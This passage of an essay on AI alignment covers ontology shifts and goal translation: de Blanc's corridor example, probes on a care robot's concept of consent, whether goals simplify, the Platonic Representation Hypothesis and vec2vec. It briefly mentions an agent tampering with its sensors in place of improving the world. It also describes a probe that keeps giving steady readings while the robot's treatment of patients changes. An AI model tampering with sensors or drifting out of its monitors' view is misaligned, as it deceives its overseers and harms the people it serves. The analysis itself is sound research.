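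De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models that lets each predict the other's results as accurately as possible. It measures accuracy by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the models' predictions of what the agent will see and where each move will take it. The best translation matched both ends of the corridor correctly. It matched the second square of the new corridor to the second of the old one and the fourth to the third, and split the middle square about evenly between those two old squares. The translated utility was (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), as most people would expect.

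The answer would be less obvious if the agent's goal were to stand on the second square. The same translation would give (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which makes the middle square half as good as the second. The 0.5 comes from how the method matches the squares, not from anyone's choice, and a different method might assign another value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

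An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which keep the same form when its theories change. But de Blanc points out that people care about the world, not the readings, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors instead of improving the world.

Orthogonal objects that a pointer to a concept can break when the concept changes, and this also applies to probes. Suppose developers train a probe to detect whether a care robot considers a patient's consent. If further training splits the robot's concept of consent into "said yes" and "understood the risks", the probe will still produce a number, but it may track only the first. The developers would then see a steady reading while the robot's treatment of confused patients changed.

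How often this happens is an empirical question. OLMo's earliest persona vectors could still steer the finished chatbot, which suggests that some directions keep working through large changes in the model. But those changes happened within one training run, and a system that revised its whole understanding of the world might change much more.

### Whether goals simplify as concepts do

Some alignment researchers have debated whether greater intelligence would simplify a system's goals. Those who think it would argue that more intelligent systems compress their picture of the world, as physicists explain many facts with a few laws. A system's goals are part of what it represents, so it might compress them too. In the extreme case, it might replace a rich goal such as human flourishing with the goal of making as many copies as possible of some simple object.

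Critics object that good compression preserves what it compresses. General relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's theory of gravity for slow objects in weak gravity, so someone who wants to land a probe on the Moon can keep that goal after learning Einstein's theory. They also point out that more intelligent creatures represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people cannot understand.

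Defenders of the argument reply that goals and beliefs are hard to separate, since wanting something can be much like believing that it would be good. A mind that simplifies its beliefs might therefore simplify its goals too. This reply shows how a goal could change without anyone training the system to change it, but it doesn't show that the change would be large or would favour simple objects, and people often find that their values become more complicated as they learn.

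If the critics are right, developers could keep a goal space by translating its axes whenever a system's concepts change. But even a perfect translation would not be enough if, as the defenders hold, the goal itself changes with the concepts.

### Do different models share concepts?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, they gave image models pictures and language models the matching captions, then checked whether an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. For example, if four of the ten pictures nearest to a dog picture match four of the ten captions nearest to its caption, the overlap is 0.4.

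More capable language and image models overlapped more, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Similar models may also agree because they learned from similar data, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is why the models' utilities agree.

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, a method that translates one model's text embeddings into another's without any examples of matching pairs. It trains a translator to produce embeddings that are statistically indistinguishable from the second model's real ones, preserve the relations between texts, and return to their starting points when translated back. The cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one was as high as 0.92 for some pairs of models, which is evidence that those models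 organise text in similar ways.

A cosine of 0.92 still leaves an angle of about 23 degrees. That is close enough to find documents on the same subject, but it may not be close enough to distinguish an instruction to ask for consent from one to ignore it. Text embedding models also do similar jobs on similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system that learned by controlling a robot.

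A translation could also work well for the most prominent differences but fail on subtler ones. Similarly, the first component of the roles in Lu and colleagues' study was similar across the three models, but the third was not.

### From shared concepts to shared coordinates

Two systems could share concepts and still have different goal coordinates. Ana and Carla agree on what a beach, a mountain and a home are, yet their goals are 60 degrees apart. The shared concepts give them common axes, but locating their goals on those axes also requires finding out how much each traveller values each outcome.

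Matching concepts by their structure alone can also reverse a goal. In de Blanc's corridor, both models use the same sensor signals and commands, which distinguish the two ends. Without them, the corridor is symmetrical, so a translation that swapped left and right would fit as well as the correct one, and the goal of standing at the right-hand end would become the goal of standing at the left-hand end. Human language is much less symmetrical, so vec2vec can usually find the right match, but researchers comparing goals would still want to check it with examples whose meaning they already know.
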